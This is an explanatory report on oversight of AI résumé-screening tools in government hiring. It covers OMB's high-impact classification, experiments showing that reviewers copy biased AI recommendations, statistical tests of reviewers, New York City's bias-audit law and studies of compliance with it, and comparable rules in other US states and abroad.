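Kupor and Anex-Ries agree that the high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool, but they disagree about whether an advisory tool needs testing, monitoring and an appeal process. M-25-21 gives each side some support. In a footnote, OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. Elsewhere it warns that AI creates risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, and even when the people involved don't know how much it influenced them. Kupor's reading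 of the definition is defensible, but it depends on officials knowing what influenced them.

Requiring officials to read every file in full also limits how much time the AI can save. At five minutes each, Hawai‘i's backlog of 5,500 applications would take one person more than eleven weeks to read. The memo doesn't bind the state, but a federal agency with the same backlog would have to do all of that reading to keep its tool out of the high-impact category. The AI could save only the time spent searching for evidence. If an agency reports much larger savings, its officials are probably reading less than the memo requires.

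### How agencies classify their tools

Agencies publish their classifications in annual inventories of AI uses, although the Defense Department doesn't have to. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a number of agencies had already used similar reasoning in their latest inventories, often concluding that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make a decision.

The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had more than 50 high-impact uses and moved a few others to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It explained that a visa-applicant database was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. It gave no explanation for a traveller-identity tool and deleted the risk-management information it had previously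 published about it. It also raised one airport-security tool to high-impact.

Neither downgraded tool screens job applicants, but an agency could also downgrade one that does, leaving an outside auditor with less information. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that the decisions that most needed an explanation received the least. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination with its justification, so an unexplained downgrade does not comply with the rule unless the agency has published its reasons elsewhere.

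The inventory also listed an AI résumé screener at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency where the résumé-sorting error occurred. The agency had labelled the tool high-impact, first deployed it in January 2026, and retired it by July. At least one agency therefore treated résumé screening as high-impact before OPM advised otherwise. There appears to be no government-wide count of hiring tools by classification. The next round of inventories should give the first indication of how many agencies have followed OPM's advice.

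### Experiments with biased recommendations

Human review is usual outside government too. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reviewers correct a biased model. They analysed the choices of 528 people, recruited online in the United States, for 16 jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified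 candidate therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

In the first round, participants saw no recommendations. In the other rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on tests of three embedding models, which match texts by similarity. The table gives the estimates for the eight higher-paid jobs.

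| Simulated AI | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and complete bias about 90% of the time. Reversing the complete bias moved the share who favoured White candidates from 9% to 90%. The recommendations must therefore have determined which group was favoured in at least 81% of cases, so they look very much like a principal basis for the choices, even though a person made every one.

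The four main candidates in the experiment were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose among them. The result doesn't show that they would have passed over a better candidate on its advice, which matters for merit hiring. The simulated bias was also far larger than the name effects researchers have found in recent chat models. The result suggests that reviewers pass on whatever bias they are given, but it doesn't show that the bias in real hiring will be this large.

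The experiment may also overstate how well reviewers perform. Wilson and colleagues discarded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, but an agency can't discard the decisions of its inattentive reviewers. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor sometimes shifted their choices towards them, so scepticism gave limited protection.

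The University of Washington reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. The paper directly compares participants who took the test first with those who took it second, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so an agency shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

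Professionals followed AI much less closely in a European Commission experiment, but its bias still affected their choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 528 people do timed sums and play a game that involved repaying a loan. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of these people, and earned more if the people they chose had performed well. One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

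The professionals chose the applicant with the higher AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed widely, and they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the discriminatory AI. The warning evidently didn't prevent this. The AI systems were simple statistical models, not LLMs, and arithmetic is a crude proxy for job performance. Still, the experiment shows that frequent overrides don't prove that people are correcting bias.

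The overrides also generally didn't improve decisions, since most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced people who worked alone about as much, so the AI didn't remove their influence or increase it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether they had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house policy group, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination, although European law relies on it for high-risk systems.

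Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that front-line public officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Officials will therefore scrutinize a model least when its errors match their own. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that people relied less on AI recommendations once they noticed the bias. Bias is harder to notice when an official reads one application at a time, because each rejection can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many files.

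### A case where people narrowed the gap

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, reduced the gender gap in an AI's candidate suggestions. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). For each job, a model that matches CVs to job adverts suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000. Recruiters could use or ignore the list, and could always search the database themselves. The system hid names, photos, ages and gender.

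The table shows the rate at which women in the database reached each group of candidates, divided by the rate for men. A value of 1 means equal rates.

| Candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.71 |
| Those recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Those recruiters then found by their own search | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted for these jobs | 0.85 |
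| Everyone contacted for jobs where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

The first four rows cover the same 37,070 jobs, so they are good evidence that recruiters narrowed the gap. The last row covers different jobs, which recruiters had chosen to handle without the AI. The measure compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so it also depends on how many of the jobs were in fields dominated by men. The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 could therefore come from the mix of jobs, although Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. A ratio closer to 1 also doesn't show that recruiters contacted better-suited people, and Jobindex, where Kaya works, doesn't know who was hired.

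The study suggests several reasons why review helped. The model had learned from candidates' feedback on jobs that recruiters had suggested to them. Kaya and Bogers think it may have picked up a bias from when recruiters could see names and photos, which were hidden from the recruiters in the study. The women's ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.73 among the CVs they saw to 0.78 among those they opened and 0.85 among the people they contacted. Above all, the recruiters could look beyond the list, and their own searches produced the smallest gap. A federal manager who receives a ranked certificate usually can't look beyond it.

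Reviewers may also check a better model less carefully. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, a problem Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

### Applicants no one reads

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can correct the model only on the applications she reads. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply, 500 from each of two groups, and the model scores one group 0.2 standard deviations too low, which is roughly the largest average gap that Gaebler and colleagues found in the Texas teaching applications. If an official reads only the 100 highest-scoring applications, about 59 will come from the favoured group and 41 from the other, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70.

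If she then judges those 100 people impartially and interviews 20, on average 12 will be from the first group and 8 from the second. To get back to ten of each, she would have to favour the second group, which could itself be unlawful. She also has no reason to try, because she cannot tell from the 100 files who is missing.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a worked example on hiring that defines the main risk as judging applicants less suitable than they are. An agency is least likely to discover this kind of error, and can miss it for years, because interviewers may notice when the model has overrated an applicant, but nobody reviews the applicants it ranked low.

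Reviewing files against the stated criteria won't reveal a mistake in the criteria either. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but generative AI was defining job qualifications, writing interview scoring guides and summarising conversations with candidates. If a chatbot adds an unnecessary qualification to a job advert, an official who checks every résumé against the advert will reject people who could do the job but lack that qualification.

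The interviews can't show how common this is. Of the 22 participants, 19 came from the 560 people the researchers contacted on LinkedIn, and three came through personal contacts and referrals. All described their own work from memory. But the finding supports the condition that officials validate AI-drafted criteria before using them. Surati and colleagues also warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, may lose the skills they need to question the AI, which could weaken review over time even if the procedure stayed the same.

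### Measuring the review

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they can't show by themselves whether review works. Let $e$ be the share of files the model gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

$$\text{override rate} = ec + (1-e)f$$

$$\text{errors after review} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

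If the model is wrong about 10% of files, the following reviewers all override it equally often.

| | Model's errors corrected | Correct results wrongly changed | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Reviewer C | 10% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 17.5% |

Reviewer A removes most of the errors, B barely improves on the model, and C makes the results much worse. An override rate near zero is still a warning sign unless the agency has separate evidence that the model is almost always right. The agency should also record whether each override advanced or rejected the applicant, since a reviewer who reinstates rejected applicants from one group more often than from another can create a gap that the model did not.

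An agency can test whether reviewers catch the model's errors by giving them invented applications, some with planted errors in the model's output. Some qualified applicants should be rated unqualified, some unqualified applicants should be rated qualified, and the rest should be rated correctly. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the true share they catch is probably between 63% and 90%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, because a missing licence is easier to spot than a slightly unfair score.

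An agency can quantify the principal-basis test the same way. It gives the same invented files to two randomly chosen sets of reviewers, telling one set that the AI found the applicants qualified and the other that it found them unqualified. If 85% of the files pass in the first set and 35% in the second, the AI's finding decided the outcome in at least half of the reviews. Neither OMB nor OPM has set a limit for this figure, but an agency with that result could hardly claim that the record alone justified its decisions.

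*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who see the prediction with reasons tied to evidence in the file. This would show whether explanations help reviewers find errors or just make the AI more convincing. It also suggests measuring decision time and the severity of errors, and checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups or types of job. Decision time is useful mainly for detecting cursory reviews, since an official who approves a file in 20 seconds hasn't read the whole application. A longer review doesn't rule out deference, because an official who takes ten minutes may still have accepted the AI's prediction uncritically.

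When no one reads the applications the model screens out, the agency needs a blind second review. It draws a random sample from everyone the model rejected or ranked too low to be read, and gives the files to specialists who don't see the model's output. Suppose the model rejected 5,000 people and the specialists find 6 qualified applicants in a sample of 200. The best estimate is that the model rejected 150 qualified people, with a plausible range of about 70 to 320. Even if the specialists found none in a sample of 300, as many as 50 of the 5,000 could be qualified. Two specialists should read some of the files independently to measure how often people disagree with each other, so that the agency doesn't count every disagreement with the model as the model's error.

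The memo doesn't require any of these tests of reviewers. But Kupor offers model wording for a finding that a tool isn't high-impact, in which the agency promises to revisit the finding if tests or audits show that its human review isn't working as documented. An agency that adopts this wording and then finds its officials approving planted errors would have to reconsider whether the seven practices apply.

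## Mandated audits and what compliance studies find

Federal agencies can mostly decide for themselves whether to compare pass rates or test their reviewers. New York City, by contrast, has required bias audits of certain screening software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. Anyone who uses this software for jobs in the city must have an outside auditor check it for differences between groups, and must post the results. Most of the evidence about mandated audits comes from this law.

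### Which tools New York's law covers

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. It excludes spreadsheets, databases and similar everyday programs. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, defined that phrase narrowly.

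Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The output must be a score, label, recommendation or ranking. An LLM that ranks résumés meets this requirement, but one that only summarises them probably doesn't, even if a manager rejects applicants based on the summary.

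The test of weight is easy to get around. Suppose an agency interviews every applicant and counts the model's score for 30% of the total, a questionnaire for 30% and the interview for 40%. The model doesn't have the largest weight, so the tool is outside the second part of the definition. But a criterion's real influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If the weights are $w_i$, the standard deviations are $s_i$ and the criteria are uncorrelated, criterion $i$ accounts for this share of the variation in the total:

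$$\frac{(w_i s_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_j s_j)^2}$$

If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the other two components' scores have one of 5, the model accounts for about 85% of the differences between applicants' total scores. The employer could still truthfully report that the interview had the largest weight.

Two employers can therefore use the same product on the same kind of applicant and have different duties. Employers make this judgement themselves, and the law has no procedure for challenging it. The department's guidance narrows the law further by excluding software that searches a résumé bank for people who haven't applied. The law also applies only if the job is based at least part-time at an office in the city, or is a remote job attached to one.

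*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City's law on automated employment decision tools as covering city agencies as well as private employers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classes the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* as applying primarily to the private sector. Both descriptions can be correct if most of the affected employers are private. A city ordinance wouldn't ordinarily bind a federal agency, even one with an office in Manhattan.

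A separate law, Local Law 35, requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year. A spokesperson for the city's technology office told City & State (2026) that the March report listed a record number of tools. The same article describes a state audit that found the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

### How auditors calculate the figures

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The results must also include the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and rate.

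The rule includes a worked example of 2,571 applicants whose tables contradict each other. One table shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants passing, or 50%. Another, which splits the same people by sex, shows 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women passing, or about 44% and 43%. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 on the first set of figures and 0.84 on the second. A mistake of this size in the city's own example suggests that someone other than the auditor should check the arithmetic in real audits.

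The only ratio below 0.8 in that example is for Native American women. Seven of the 17 passed, and one more pass would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. They made up less than 2% of the sample, so the auditor could have left the ratio out. Excluding such small groups protects readers from figures that mean little, but they may then never appear in the results, however many years of audits an employer posts.

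For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Employers rarely advance exactly half their applicants, and a gap that looks modest at the median grows as the cut-off rises. The table assumes two groups of equal size with normally distributed scores, where one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower.

| Share of applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
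|---|---|
| 50% (the median, as in a New York audit) | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.66 |

An agency that interviews its top tenth could post a ratio of 0.85 without breaking the audit rule, even if its actual ratio was 0.70. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores, which takes little extra work once the auditor has the data.

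The data should come from real use of the tool, but several employers can pool their data. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. The study of pymetrics records showed that combined figures can hide a gap in particular jobs. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' records, and one with too few records can use "test data", for which the department sets no standards.

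The same guidance forbids auditors from using names or software to infer an applicant's missing race or sex. This avoids misclassifying applicants, but leaves the data incomplete when they decline to answer.

### Auditors, posting and penalties

An auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city doesn't license auditors or keep an approved list. A vendor can commission an audit of its own product. The fee alone doesn't make the auditor dependent, but a firm that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to favor the vendor.

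Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how they access the system and what evidence they collect. An auditor may examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process, or part of it. For an LLM, that choice could determine whether the audit covers the agency's instructions and cut-off or only the vendor's standard settings.

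The employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, with the date it began using the tool, and keep it there for at least six months after the last use. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

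Penalties under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. The law sets no penalty for a bad audit result, so an employer can post an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

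The law does not require the vendor to have its product audited, so an agency has good reason to require data access and cooperation with auditors in the purchase contract.

### What happened when students looked for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job-seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

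| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. An employer with no audit on its site may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The researchers therefore don't read the table as showing that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider can count only the employers that comply.

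Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place within five months of the law taking effect, so the rates might differ today or for hourly work.

Almost all of the published results were favourable, with nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

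An employer can act rationally by withholding a bad audit. A city fine is limited and, on the record so far, unlikely, while a posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit. When Wright and colleagues wrote, employers also risked action by the EEOC. The federal retreat from disparate-impact cases in 2025 and 2026 has reduced that risk, but private plaintiffs can still use results posted on an employer's website.

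### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city appeared to keep no public collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool is in use.

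The results look worse here than in the earlier study, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but the two findings measure different things. A full audit can contain 23 ratios. Three equal 1 by definition, which leaves 20 that could fall below 0.8, and ratios for small groups will sometimes do so by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

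Missing information was a larger problem than the ratios themselves. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several cases more applicants were missing from the calculations than were included in them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If $a$ members of a group applied, $s$ of them passed, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies in the range

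$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Suppose 250 of 500 men and 180 of 400 women passed, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 100 were all women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72, if they all failed and the women's pass rate was 36%, to 1.12, if they all passed. An audit that reports 0.90 without this range gives readers too much confidence in the figure.

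Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this worst-case assumption. If the applicants of unknown race or sex instead belonged to each group in the same proportions as the rest, 28% could have been. Neither figure estimates how many tools failed. An auditor could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many of the applicants of unknown race or sex passed, which the city doesn't require.

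In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what job the tool was screening for. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. This usually meant that the auditor had compared groups with something other than the highest-scoring group. Some employers' reports on the same vendor's tools contained identical results, probably because they drew on the same pooled data, and readers couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

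About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour no group on average, so these audits will usually find nothing wrong and provide no evidence about the tool. Some auditors and vendors drew sweeping conclusions from weak evidence. One dashboard based only on test data showed every result in green, and one auditor passed tools despite lacking data on most applicants' race or sex.

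### The state comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They called the city's information line, 311, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

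The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the posting of results. The department had mostly not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department took the names of these 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had already published something. The count therefore shows how much a casual reading of an audit can miss, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers ignore the law. Choosing companies this way also rewards employers for posting nothing, since they are less likely to be reviewed.

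The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. This is a weak defence when complaints get misdirected and applicants often don't know that software scored them. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, demonstrations of tools, and monitoring of annual audit dates. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had reported, or to investigate all of the potential violations the comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

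Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did.

Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to review their automated hiring tools.

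### Illinois, California, New Jersey and Colorado

Other states have mostly extended ordinary discrimination law to AI instead of requiring an outside audit. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, and prohibit discriminatory uses and the use of postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The Act covers state and local government employers, who don't have to test their tools or publish results. A person who suspects discrimination can complain to the state's human rights department.

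California's civil-rights regulations on automated decisions took effect in October 2025, and they too apply to public and private employers. They don't require bias testing, but a court may consider whether an employer tested, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, which gives a rejected applicant who sues a better chance of finding out what the LLM received and returned. The state's separate privacy rules on automated decisions cover businesses but not government agencies.

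New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules under its own anti-discrimination law in December 2025, while federal agencies were abandoning theirs. The rules cover automated hiring tools and public employers. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest, and can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. A New Jersey county therefore can't rely on the Justice Department's narrower reading of Title VII. The county has no duty to commission an audit, but would find it hard to defend an LLM screen without one.

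As passed, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set the most extensive requirements for systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, including hiring. It required employers to run a risk-management programme, assess the system every year, tell applicants about it, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. Employers could do the assessment themselves and didn't have to publish it. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law applied to those "doing business" in Colorado, which doesn't clearly include a county or state agency.

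In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its 2024 law from February to 30 June 2026, and critics, including the governor, kept pressing for a narrower law. Employers in the state should check the text in force before building a compliance programme around the 2024 version.

### Federal pre-emption and the Eightfold suit

Congress could override these state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to displace them. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still described states and cities as acting without comprehensive national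 legislation.

The order also called for the proposed legislation to leave states in control of their own purchase and use of AI. If Congress followed that approach, a state could lose the power to regulate private companies' résumé screeners but still set conditions for its own. State agencies could then require audits through their contracts and personnel rules.

Job applicants can also challenge screening tools under credit-reporting law. In January 2026, two applicants sued the hiring-software vendor Eightfold in a California court. They allege that it gathers information about applicants and scores their likely success in a job without giving them the protections of the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Eightfold has said it uses data that candidates and its customers supply.

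The Act applies when a company assembles information about people and sells reports on them to others, including employers. Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get permission. It must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report. The reporting company must take reasonable steps to make its reports accurate and must investigate disputes. If courts accept that an applicant's score is such a report, applicants will be able to see and correct errors in their own files, which they cannot do with an impact ratio.

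The theory fits well when a vendor adds outside data to an application, but poorly when an agency writes its own prompt and runs its own model, because no outside company then supplies a report. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024) that people can sue the federal government for violating the Act, a ruling that covers federal agencies that buy reports.

### Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia

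The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain, this makes the provider, usually the vendor, responsible for documented risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight throughout the system's life. The provider must also meet standards of accuracy and robustness. It normally certifies its own compliance for recruitment tools, so the EU requires much more than New York does but doesn't require an independent auditor.

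A provider can argue that its tool isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exception resembles the US federal principal-basis test but, unlike that test, is unavailable if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. Most tools that score applicants do this, even if an official makes the final decision.

Public bodies have two extra duties. Before first using a high-risk hiring tool, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including who may be harmed, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must also register their use of the tool, with a summary of that assessment, in an EU database, and can't use a tool that its provider hasn't registered. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides to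 what extent public authorities can be fined.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems they were already using. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main date to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A European agency's current obligations to applicants depend on that postponement.

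Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, and others inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. Some suppliers collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Because the regulator examined the companies' internal practices, it could find problems that a table of pass rates would not show. But participation was voluntary, and suppliers with the worst practices may have declined.

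British public employers also have a duty to consider equality in their work. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the vendor's wish to keep details confidential did not excuse the force. The same reasoning could apply to a public body that buys an LLM screening tool and never tests it for bias.

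Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels, then publish the assessment. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside peer review and a human decision-maker. Amendments in 2023 extended the directive to internal services, including hiring. Failure to comply leads to management consequences rather than fines. Since 2023, Canadian law has also required those who hire for the public service to check assessment methods for biases and barriers, including barriers for people with disabilities, before using them.

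Australia's evidence comes from appeals. In 2021–22 the Merit Protection Commissioner, who reviews employment decisions in the federal public service, overturned 11 promotions at Services Australia, the benefits agency. The promotions came from a recruitment round that used AI-assisted and automated tools, including psychometric tests and recorded video answers. People reassessed the candidates and concluded that the agency hadn't promoted the best ones.

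These eleven cases don't give an error rate, because only people who appealed had their cases reviewed. Decisions by human panels are also sometimes overturned on appeal. The cases are still unusually direct evidence on merit, because the reviewers assessed who was better for the job, not just whether groups passed equally often. Applicants from outside the service have no right to this review, so the same tools could make the same mistakes about them without anyone finding out.

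### Narrow audits and broader ones

| Rule | Who must check the tool | What outsiders can see | Public employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent auditor, every year | Pass rates and impact ratios | City agencies |
| Illinois | Nobody | Notice that the employer uses AI | Covered |
| California | Nobody, though testing may help a defence | No regular results | Covered |
| New Jersey | Nobody, though a defence needs evidence | No regular results | Covered |
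| Colorado, 2024 text | The employer, every year | General statement about its systems | Unclear |
| European Union | The provider, plus a rights assessment by public bodies | Database entry and summary | Covered, with extra duties |
| Canada | The department, with peer review at higher levels | Impact assessment | Federal departments |

None of these rules requires an employer to show the public that applicants who score higher tend to do better work. A New York audit doesn't cover validity. Europe's accuracy requirement comes closer, but a provider could meet it by showing that the model extracts qualifications correctly, without showing that those qualifications matter for the job. The rules address reliability slightly better, because Europe's robustness requirement should cover an LLM that scores the same résumé differently on different days.

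Disability is hard to measure with an impact ratio. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and a single category would combine people whom a tool affects in different ways. A tool that scores video interviews may give a lower score to someone with a speech impairment but have no effect on someone who uses a wheelchair. Canada's duty to look for barriers suits this problem better than a calculation, and an agency can add direct tests, such as changing how an application mentions a career gap caused by illness.

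The case for narrow audits is that they are feasible. An auditor with a spreadsheet can calculate New York's ratios in a day once the data is clean, and a small town could afford that more easily than a five-year validity study. Auditors all use nearly the same formula, so outsiders can find mistakes, as Gerchick and colleagues did. A long impact assessment is harder to check and easier to fill with reassurances. Wright and colleagues also credit the law with making some employers measure their results and reconsider whether they need the tools, and at least one employer stopped using them in the city.

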